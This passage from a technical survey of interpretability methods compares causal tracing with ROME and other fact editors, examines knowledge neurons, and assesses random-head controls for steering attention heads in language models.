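| Fewer top-ranked, plus neighbours | 70.22 | 67.65 | 70.14 | 71.64 |

In this comparison, the partly random sets did worse than the top-ranked ones for every score, but by only 0.8 to 5 percentage points. Using neighbours improved on the top-ranked set by 1 to 1.7 points. Such large changes to the list made little difference, so a good steering result is poor evidence that each feature on the list belongs there. Some of the neighbours are also odd. For one feature about differing values in relationships, the nearest neighbours concerned women's health at work and programming errors.

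### Judging explanations by intervention

If steering is often the purpose of interpretability, we could judge interpretability methods by how well they steer. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* as a test of both correctness and usefulness. For example, if a feature is correctly labelled "references to Paris", raising it should make the model mention Paris more often.

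To compare different methods, they write each one as an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into interpretable features $z$, and a decoder that turns edited features back into an activation:

$$z=f(x),\qquad z_i\to\alpha\max_j z_j,\qquad \hat x'=g(z')$$

SAEs already have a decoder. For the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation to get token scores, Bhalla and colleagues use an approximate inverse of that matrix. For the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction, they invert both steps. For probes, they add the probe's weight vector to the activation. Since the same $\alpha$ can produce edits of very different sizes across methods, they compare interventions by how far they move the activation.

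Bhalla and colleagues measured intervention success rate, which is how often the intended topic appears in the output, and the trade-off between success and coherence, which includes grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They tested ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts on four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. The two lenses did better than SAEs and probes, which they attribute to wrong labels on SAE features and to probes learning accidental correlations. All the methods were inconsistent across topics and models and often made the text less coherent. Simple prompting did better.

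The proposal puts methods with very different outputs on a common scale and exposes labels that fail when somebody uses them. An engineer can also use it directly to choose a tool for control.

Intervention works less well as a test of whether an explanation is correct. The logit lens has a built-in advantage when the goal is to make a model output "coffee", because its edit writes the output direction for that word into the residual stream. The edit could succeed even if the model had no representation of coffee at that layer. Very different vectors can also have the same effect, so success doesn't show which one the model itself uses. And a correct explanation can fail the test. The layer 8 feature in Arad and colleagues' study responds to the word "primary", so a label describing it that way would be accurate, but turning the feature up does not make the model produce "primary". Before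 using intervention to judge a label, we need to know whether the label describes what activates the feature or what the feature does to the output.

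## Correlation studies: does locating a fact predict where to edit it?

Researchers can test a selector directly on factual knowledge by scoring every layer of a model for one fact, editing that fact at each layer in turn, and calculating whether the scores predict which edits work. In 2023, this test gave a correlation close to zero for causal tracing, the best-known method of locating facts.

### Causal tracing

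In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to study where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Causal tracing is a version of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. The researcher first runs the model normally on "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it predicts "Seattle". The researcher then runs it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Finally, the researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the normal run. The tracing effect is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

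Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Researchers restore these outputs in several neighbouring layers together because one block's output has little effect alone. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

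### ROME's rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this conclusion. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a memory that returns a value $v$ when it receives a key $k$, so that $Wk = v$. The key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short random texts that precede it. To make the model answer "Paris", an optimiser searches for an output vector $v_*$ that raises the probability of "Paris" without changing the model's general description of the Space Needle. The edit is then

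$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. ROME is therefore a fitted edit, and tracing determines only where to apply it.

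Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to insert into a model. After the edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100 per cent of cases and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. It still preferred the right answer for similar subjects 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before. They also varied the layer and token they edited, and edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the tracing effects had also peaked. They took this to confirm that the middle layers store facts.

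Both peaks are averages over many facts, so their agreement does not show that a fact whose tracing peak is in layer 17 is easiest to edit there.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact predicts where to edit it. It used 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Editing methods usually changed GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

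They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, the achieved share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 scores $0.95/0.98\approx 0.97$. For tracing, they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and measured the share of the lost probability this recovered.

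The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It would be positive if facts were easiest to edit where tracing finds them. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

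Editing success depends less on the choice of layer than the 94.7 per cent figure suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance must therefore come from the last layer, where edits did much worse. At the other layers almost every edit succeeded, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict.

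This ceiling could hide a real relationship, but Hase and colleagues' other results make that unlikely, because they left plenty of variation for tracing to explain. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in ROME's scores, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers fine-tuned five neighbouring layers instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 77.5 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and tracing added 0.2 points.

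They reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with a wider tracing window, and with tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token. The conclusion also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. To check whether the result could be explained by facts being spread so widely that every edit hits part of them, they repeated the regression on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points.

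### Four other editing tasks

ROME edits a model to give a false answer to a normal prompt, whereas tracing restores the true answer when the prompt is noisy. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks to test whether this difference caused the mismatch. The table below shows the tasks for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last four columns give the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the regressions explain.

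| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Raise "Sweden" | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the answer given to the noisy prompt | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower "Spain" | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Raise "Spain" | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
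| Fact Forcing | Raise "Spain" when the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Fact Forcing is the task most similar to tracing, and with fine-tuning it gave the strongest relationship, an extra 3.2 points. Fact Amplification has the same target answer without the noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy input. The gain has little practical value, because nobody needs a model to answer prompts with scrambled subjects. Even for this task, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results.

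The result for Fact Erasure matters more in practice, because unlearning methods that begin by locating their target depend on the location of a fact being useful for removing it. However, an optimiser can also lower the probability of "Spain" by adding something in another layer that opposes it, which leaves the original source of the answer in place.

### Why both measurements can be right

This mismatch differs from the failures of saliency maps that ignore a model's weights. Tracing is a causal measurement, because restoring the activation brings the answer back. It identifies the activations that carry a fact during one run of the model, while an editing experiment identifies the weights that someone can change to override the fact, and there may be many more of those.

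Suppose three MLP blocks contribute 0, 5 and 0 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and noise removes the 5. Restoring the second block alone brings back the whole lead, so tracing correctly identifies that block as the source. But an edit fitted to produce "Paris" could add −10 to any one block's contribution and change the total to −5, so the tracing result doesn't help choose where to make this edit. A fixed edit, such as setting a block's output to zero, would remove the lead only at the second block, as tracing would predict. Hase and colleagues tested only fitted edits, so their results do not rule out a closer match between tracing and fixed edits.

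They offer a similar explanation for the real model: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about the subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

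Meng and colleagues had already conjectured in 2022 that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, the best layer should not vary from fact to fact, and the correlation within the middle layers should be near zero. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for each fact than against the original account of how facts are recalled. That account is harder to reconcile with the success of edits outside the middle layers, or with the many facts whose tracing peaks are also outside them.

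The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found give a more specific reason why edits can work in layers that don't recall the fact. For an intervention along a single direction of an MLP's activations, there is a rank-one weight edit that has the same effect at that token. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect that working fact edits exist in most MLP blocks between two communicating components, whether or not the block recalls the fact.

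A successful ROME edit is therefore very weak evidence of where a fact is stored. If we treat the average rewrite scores as rough pass rates, an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time at layer 6 and at least 96 per cent at most other layers, so the likelihood ratio between layer 6 and any of those layers is at most about 1.03. Wang and Veitch raise the same problem for attention heads.

Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when applied there. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for choosing that token, too.

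### Knowledge neurons

A similar dispute concerns single neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a sentence. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each MLP neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the right answer as they raised that neuron's activation from zero to its actual value. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact, about four per fact, and called them knowledge neurons.

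Dai and colleagues then checked their selection by intervening on the neurons. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect in either test. To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and added a multiple of the new answer's embedding. The model then gave the new answer in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

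The test with zeroed neurons is weaker evidence than it seems. Because only one neuron changes at a time, its score is exactly the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero. Zeroing several neurons with large positive scores will therefore usually lower the probability, unless they interact strongly. This confirms that the neurons influence the answer, but they could do so without storing the fact. The factual edits are a stronger test because they insert new content, but they failed about two-thirds of the time. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, knowledge-neuron edits made the model prefer the new answer in 28.7 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2 per cent before any edit.

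Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same scoring method to grammar. In BERT, the method repeatedly identified one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which is not plural but is more common before plural nouns. These shifts overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's grammatical predictions. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use that should not be called "knowledge".

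Finding grammar neurons shows that neither a high score nor a shift in probability can distinguish a stored fact from a pattern of wording. It does not show that the fact neurons are unrelated to facts, because scoring neurons by influence will identify influential ones for any output.

They also found that ROME's edits were narrow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Meng and colleagues had warned that the edits work in only one direction, so this result doesn't show where the original association is stored. But it is evidence against the claim that the edit changed the model's knowledge of Canada.

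A more recent replication suggests that some supposed knowledge neurons have a general role and are not specific to particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found eight neurons in a single layer that were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 prompts, on facts as different as capital cities and the symbol for gold. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. If each score equaled the probability lost by deleting that neuron, the probability should have fallen, so either the neurons interact strongly or the replication calculated the scores differently. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap between the neurons for facts about different relations in BERT. The replication used only 20 prompts and does not refute that result, but it is a good reason to check for shared neurons in other models.

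Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their suggestion that a better understanding of a model's mechanism may not help people change it. They blame methods that modify only the MLP blocks, and expect better results from studying the whole circuit. Hase and colleagues themselves think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

### Newer models and editors

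GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are now old models, and ROME has several successors. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, R-ROME makes repeated edits more stable, and EMMET combines the approaches of ROME and MEMIT. Many editing methods still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) both do so, on models including Qwen and Llama 3.

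Tracing can locate the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location moved between layers 12, 16 and 20. This may weaken the link between tracing results and editing success on paraphrases. It cannot explain the near-zero correlations for the rewrite score, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt.

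An engineer, however, usually needs one good layer for the whole model, not a different one for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Gemma 3 and found that a single well-chosen layer often did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On one set of biographical facts, the best single layer of GPT-2 XL reached 82.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.0 per cent for the best layer per fact and 68.9 per cent for the layer chosen by tracing. Very different layers can also work equally well. On CounterFact, R-ROME succeeded in over 99 per cent of cases at both layer 8 and layer 35 of Gemma 3.

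They also compared tracing with random choice and with their own gradient score, LGA. For each layer $L$, LGA multiplies the gradient of the loss on the old fact by the gradient on the new one, and adds up the results over a sample of edits $i$:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

The gradients are with respect to the layer's weights $\theta_L$, which the editor will change. The table shows percentage accuracy on a set of question-answering facts.

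| Model | Test | Random layers | Tracing | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | 85.39 | 96.65 | 98.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | Paraphrase | 59.16 | 74.67 | 81.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | Edited prompt | 95.76 | 95.87 | 96.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | Paraphrase | 81.15 | 88.59 | 89.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Edited prompt | 81.97 | 85.81 | 95.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Paraphrase | 76.92 | 70.41 | 87.96 |

Tracing beat random choice in five of the six rows, so it carries some information about which layer suits a model. The random figures average only three layers, though, so they could easily have been higher or lower. LGA did best in every row, but on Gemma 3 its layer preserved only 77.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions, compared with 94.2 per cent for the layer chosen by tracing. The better layer for Gemma 3 therefore depends on how much damage to unrelated answers the engineer will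 accept.

Using weight gradients probably isn't enough to explain LGA's advantage. SaLEM, an older score that uses only the gradient on the new fact, did much worse than tracing on several of the GPT-2 XL tests.

Results for models that process images or sound are more favourable to tracing, though they compare only a few settings. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits on Gemma 3 succeeded 95.22 per cent of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.77 per cent at the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the success rate to 96 per cent but worked less well on the general test of rephrased inputs. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. This result agrees with Meng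 and colleagues' averages, but the paper does not test whether tracing predicts success for individual facts.

Some researchers now trace a model and then test which layers to edit by trying the edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2, a range that fits its tracing results, but also tests eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, as in ordinary language models, and edits also worked best at that token. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose each model's layers by trying the edits.

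## Random-location controls: when does the choice of place matter?

A model has only a few dozen layers, so Hase and colleagues could edit each fact at many of them. But it may have more than a thousand attention heads, and researchers who select a few usually compare them with heads drawn at random. In a 2025 experiment, random heads steered a model as well as the selected ones, while in several 2026 studies they hardly worked. Much of this disagreement seems to come from the kind of edit each study used.

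### Inference-time intervention on 16 heads

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in 2023 to make language models more truthful. Wang and Veitch replicated it on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question comes with several truthful and several false answers.

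ITI steers the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. If $u_h$ is the direction from a head's average activation on false answers to its average on truthful ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, then at every token the model generates ITI adds

$$\alpha\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{selected}} W_h\,\sigma_h u_h$$

to the residual stream, layer by layer, where $W_h$ projects the head's output into the stream and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this fixed edit.

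As a control, Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets of 16 heads. For each set, they computed each head's vector in the same way as for the selected heads and tried a range of strengths. Their main measure multiplies average truthfulness by average informativeness. The selected heads scored significantly higher ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the field's usual standards, this is good evidence that the 16 selected heads are special.

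### Fitting the best edit at any set of heads

Wang and Veitch then looked for the best edit that a given set of heads allows. They paired truthful answers $y^+$ with false answers $y^-$ to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and used a preference-learning objective called IPO. It minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

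where $\pi$ is the edited model's probability of an answer and $\pi_0$ the original model's. The bracket is zero once the edit has favoured the truthful answer over the false one by a margin of $1/(2\tau)$. Training has no reason to push further, which limits the damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The optimiser could change only a rank-one update to each layer's attention output matrix. Such an update adds to the residual stream

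$$\langle a^l, o^l\rangle\sum_h W_h\,b_h$$

where $o^l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in layer $l$, and the optimiser learns $a^l$ and the $b_h$. Here $b_h$ does the job of ITI's vector, and $\langle a^l,o^l\rangle$ replaces the constant strength with one that depends on the text. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set $b_h$ to zero for all the others.

The fitted edit produced answers that were almost always both truthful and informative when it could use every head, far better than ITI's. It did about as well when confined to the 16 selected heads. But it often did just as well on the same random sets of heads that had failed under ITI, so the highly significant advantage of the selected heads had depended on which edit was used.

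Wang and Veitch also fitted edits at 24 random heads, one at a time, because editing sixteen heads together might give the optimiser too much freedom. The edits at five of the 24 heads matched the edit that used every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. They conclude that no single place in the model controls truthfulness.

The other 19 heads did not match it, so the choice of place still matters when only one head is edited. Five matches in 24 is about 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 42 per cent, or very roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads. At 21 per cent, a random set of 16 would include at least one such head about 98 per cent of the time, so the random sets could succeed even if most heads are poor places to edit. Wang and Veitch do not report edits fitted to the selected heads one at a time, which would show whether choosing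 heads by probe accuracy finds good ones more often than choosing at random.

The edits are also not fully local. Restricting $b_h$ limits where the edit writes, but $a^l$ can still read every head in the layer. An edit that writes through a random head could therefore be using information about truthfulness from another head. Fitting the same edits with a constant strength would rule this out.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, though a smaller one than under ITI. These scores compare the probabilities the model gives to prewritten answers, so a model can rank a truthful answer above a false one and still write neither, if both are improbable. Wang and Veitch suggest that probes may find heads that matter for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, but they do not regard the scores as rigorous evidence even for that. They also conclude that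 watching a few heads is not a safe way to monitor truthfulness, because a change elsewhere in the model can alter it.

### Studies in which random heads fail

Random heads did much worse than heads chosen by attribution when Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made models obey a system prompt over a conflicting user request (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*). For example, the system prompt might demand an answer in English and the user one in French. For each prompt, they used direct logit attribution to measure how much each instruction contributed, through each head, to the first token of the response. They selected the heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. In those heads, they multiplied the value vectors, which carry the content a head copies from each token, by 3.5 for the system's instruction and by 0.25 for the user's.

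The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt, as a range over four versions of the test. An answer counts as collapsed if it keeps repeating the same phrase.

| Heads edited | System prompt followed (%) | Collapsed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–11 | – |
| Selected by direct logit attribution | 79–86 | 0.02 |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 79–86 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 81–86 | 0.29 |
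| A random half | 59–69 | 0.35 |
| All except the selected heads | 5–16 | 0.38 |

Editing everything except the selected heads achieved almost nothing, which is strong evidence that this edit has to include them to work. Editing a random half of the heads is a poor control because that half contains, on average, half of the selected heads, which is probably why it worked as well as it did. Editing all the heads was as effective as editing the selected ones, so a selector isn't needed to make the model obey. The benefit of using one is a lower rate of collapse, though collapse was rare in every condition.

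Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, steered models to solve mathematics problems when the prompt asked for a direct answer. They use ITI's edit, but the vector for each head points from its average activation on problems the model gets wrong to its average on problems it gets right. They choose heads by attribution instead of by probe. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of the model's first token in right and wrong attempts, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the score is

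$$s_h=\big(W_U^{\mathsf T}(p_+-p_-)\big)\cdot\big(W_h\,\sigma_h u_h\big)$$

The score is high if the vector pushes the first token towards the way correct answers usually begin. They tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", so steering mostly makes the model write out a short derivation. Dutta and colleagues steer the eight best heads in a band of late layers.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the selected heads raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8 to 45.0 per cent. Eight random heads from the same band gave 41.1 per cent, and the selected heads with random vectors of equal size gave 39.7. The selected heads beat the random ones by only 3.9 percentage points, and each accuracy has a standard error of roughly two points, so this is weak evidence about whether place matters. Llama on MATH-500 also gained the least of the nine combinations of model and benchmark in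 the main comparison. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same model went from 65.0 to 83.7 per cent with eight heads and to 75.1 per cent with one, but the comparison with random heads does not cover that dataset.

The evidence that direction matters is much stronger. When Dutta and colleagues reversed the vectors at the selected heads, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.9 to 46.8 per cent, well below the 65.0 per cent it scores without steering. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.6 to 28.0 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent without steering.

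Models that read images gave the clearest contrast. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, tested whether a model can tell if one object is left of, above or in front of another. They ranked heads by activation patching between two images with the objects swapped. They then took the smallest top-ranked set whose removal eliminates at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for its original answer, using the median size over 12 datasets. Their edit is

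$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,\langle h-\mu,\,v\rangle\,v$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output and $v$ is the unit vector between its averages for opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". With $\alpha=2.75$, whatever lean the head already has towards one answer becomes 3.75 times as large. The control used the same number of random heads from anywhere in the language part of the model, excluding the selected ones, with $\mu$ and $v$ computed afresh for each. They ran it with five random seeds.

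| Model | Heads steered | Accuracy change, selected (points) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Random heads to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | +7.9 | +0.1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 | +6.5 | −0.4 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | +1.4 | −0.1 | 576 |

The last column shows how many heads Stöhr and colleagues had to remove in random order to cause as much damage as removing the selected heads did. InternVL gained little because it already answered every question correctly on 10 of the 12 datasets.

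### Does optimising the edit explain the difference?

In all three 2026 studies the edit was fixed, whereas random heads succeeded for Wang and Veitch only when an optimiser fitted the edit. There is a simple reason why this could matter. Suppose that a small push $b$ at head $h$ changes the target behaviour by about $g_h\cdot b$, where $g_h$ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the head's output. Take three heads whose average activations all give the same vector, $(1,0)$:

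| Head | Gradient $g_h$ | Effect of the fixed vector | Effect of the best vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Q | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A fixed edit works only at P. An optimiser can also make an edit work at Q by finding the vector $(0,1)$, but no edit works at R. A fitted edit therefore tests whether the output responds to a head, while a fixed edit also tests whether the vector suits that head.

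Wang and Veitch's experiment supports this explanation directly, because it changed the edit while keeping the model, the questions and the random heads the same. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, where the choice of heads mattered less once an optimiser had trained the vector. Stöhr and colleagues show that a good choice of heads is not enough if the content of the edit is wrong. Projective steering of their selected heads worked, but applying an ITI-style constant shift to the same heads slightly lowered the average score on all three models.

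But random heads can also succeed with a fixed edit. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of an image. Varying the details of the selection gave 12 sets of 100 heads. Kadir and Sonntag gave the model a grid of four pictures, each matching one answer option, and forced a set of heads to attend to only one picture. Their steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than random sets drawn from the same layers. The best selected set scored about 0.17, while single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84.

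The edit in this experiment involves no optimisation, but it supplies useful content. A head forced to attend to the right picture passes on information from it, even if the head normally does something else. The distinction between fixed and fitted edits is therefore slightly too narrow. Edits at random locations work when they can bring useful content there, whether from an optimiser or from the input.

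Kadir and Sonntag did find a difference when they blocked the heads' attention to the image instead. Blocking two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more than it did for an unrelated image, a larger effect than for any of their 250 random controls. Blocking random sets had almost no effect. Whether the selected heads differ from random ones can therefore depend on the intervention.

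Fitting an edit doesn't guarantee success either. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying steps and backtracking. Probes could predict from its activations whether it would reach a right answer. Yet no steering vector consistently improved its answers, even when the vector was fitted to make right answers more likely. Adding one constant vector may be too blunt for a task in which the right next step keeps changing. Fitting an edit can make up for a poor location only if that type of edit can produce the desired behaviour.

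### When the selector and the edit share information

Wang and Veitch raise another possibility, that ITI's comparison favours the selected heads because the probe and the vector use the same activations. If a head's activations hardly differ between truthful and false answers, its probe is inaccurate and the difference between its average activations for the two kinds of answer is mostly noise.

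ITI's scaling makes this worse, because the method keeps only the direction of the difference and then shifts activations by $\alpha$ standard deviations, however small the difference was. A head with no information about truthfulness gets a full-sized push in a more or less arbitrary direction. The control therefore changes both the place and the quality of the vector, so a random head can fail just because its vector is poor.

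This partly overlaps with the explanation from optimisation, since in both cases random heads fail because they receive poor content. The two explanations differ for edits that need no estimate for each component, because poor estimates can't give selected components an advantage there. Selected components still have an advantage when Kadir and Sonntag block attention to the image. When Eswar and colleagues set rows to zero, the rows chosen by LRP raised refusals far more than random rows from the same layers. Shared statistics can therefore explain ITI's result, but not every failure of random components.

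Zeng and colleagues' edit multiplies by the same two numbers in every head, so it involves no noisy vector. Its selector and edit are nevertheless closely linked. If the system's and the user's instructions contribute $\phi_S$ and $\phi_U$ to the logit of the token the model is about to write, the edit changes the head's direct contribution by

$$2.5\,\phi_S-0.75\,\phi_U$$

Suppose the model is about to follow the user. A head with $\phi_S=-1$ and $\phi_U=2$ meets the selection rule, and editing it lowers the unwanted token's logit by 4. A head with $\phi_S=2$ and $\phi_U=-1$ does not meet the rule, and editing it raises the logit by 5.75. Applying the rule therefore largely amounts to computing the edit's direct effect in advance, so it is unsurprising that editing the remaining heads didn't help. This makes the rule good for choosing heads to edit, but it weakens the result as evidence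 for Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the selected heads drive the conflict between instructions, because the heads that respond best to this edit need not be the ones that cause the problem.

### What a fair control must match

The controls differ in ways that affect how far their results can be trusted.

| Study | Number of random heads | Layers | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Veitch (ITI) | Same | Any | Range tried on both |
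| Zeng and colleagues | Half of all heads | Any | One default |
| Dutta and colleagues | Same | Same band | Tuned on selected heads |
| Stöhr and colleagues | Same | Any | Tuned on selected heads |
| Kadir and Sonntag | Same | Same count per layer | One default |

Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, in the same numbers. The heads that Stöhr and colleagues identify as important lie in the middle and late layers, so some of their advantage over random heads could come from the choice of layer. In many recent models, several heads share one stored set of values, so an edit to those values affects them all. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for interventions, uses a stricter design in which each of the eight selected heads has a control from the same layer and sharing group, matched on how selectively it attends and how large its output is. The final comparison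 uses prompts that were not used in the selection.

The size of the push matters as well. Dutta and colleagues gave both groups the same $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ multiplies a vector whose length varies from head to head, and their score favours heads with long vectors. The random heads probably received a weaker push. Dutta and colleagues recognise the problem when they compare bands of layers, where they equalise the total

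$$D=\alpha\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{selected}}\lVert W_h\,\sigma_h u_h\rVert$$

but they did not do this for the random heads. If the selected vectors were twice as long on average, the random heads would need twice the $\alpha$. It would be better still to tune the strength separately for each random set, as one would if it were the selected set. The same goes for every other step that used data, as in Eftekharizadeh's control with scrambled labels.

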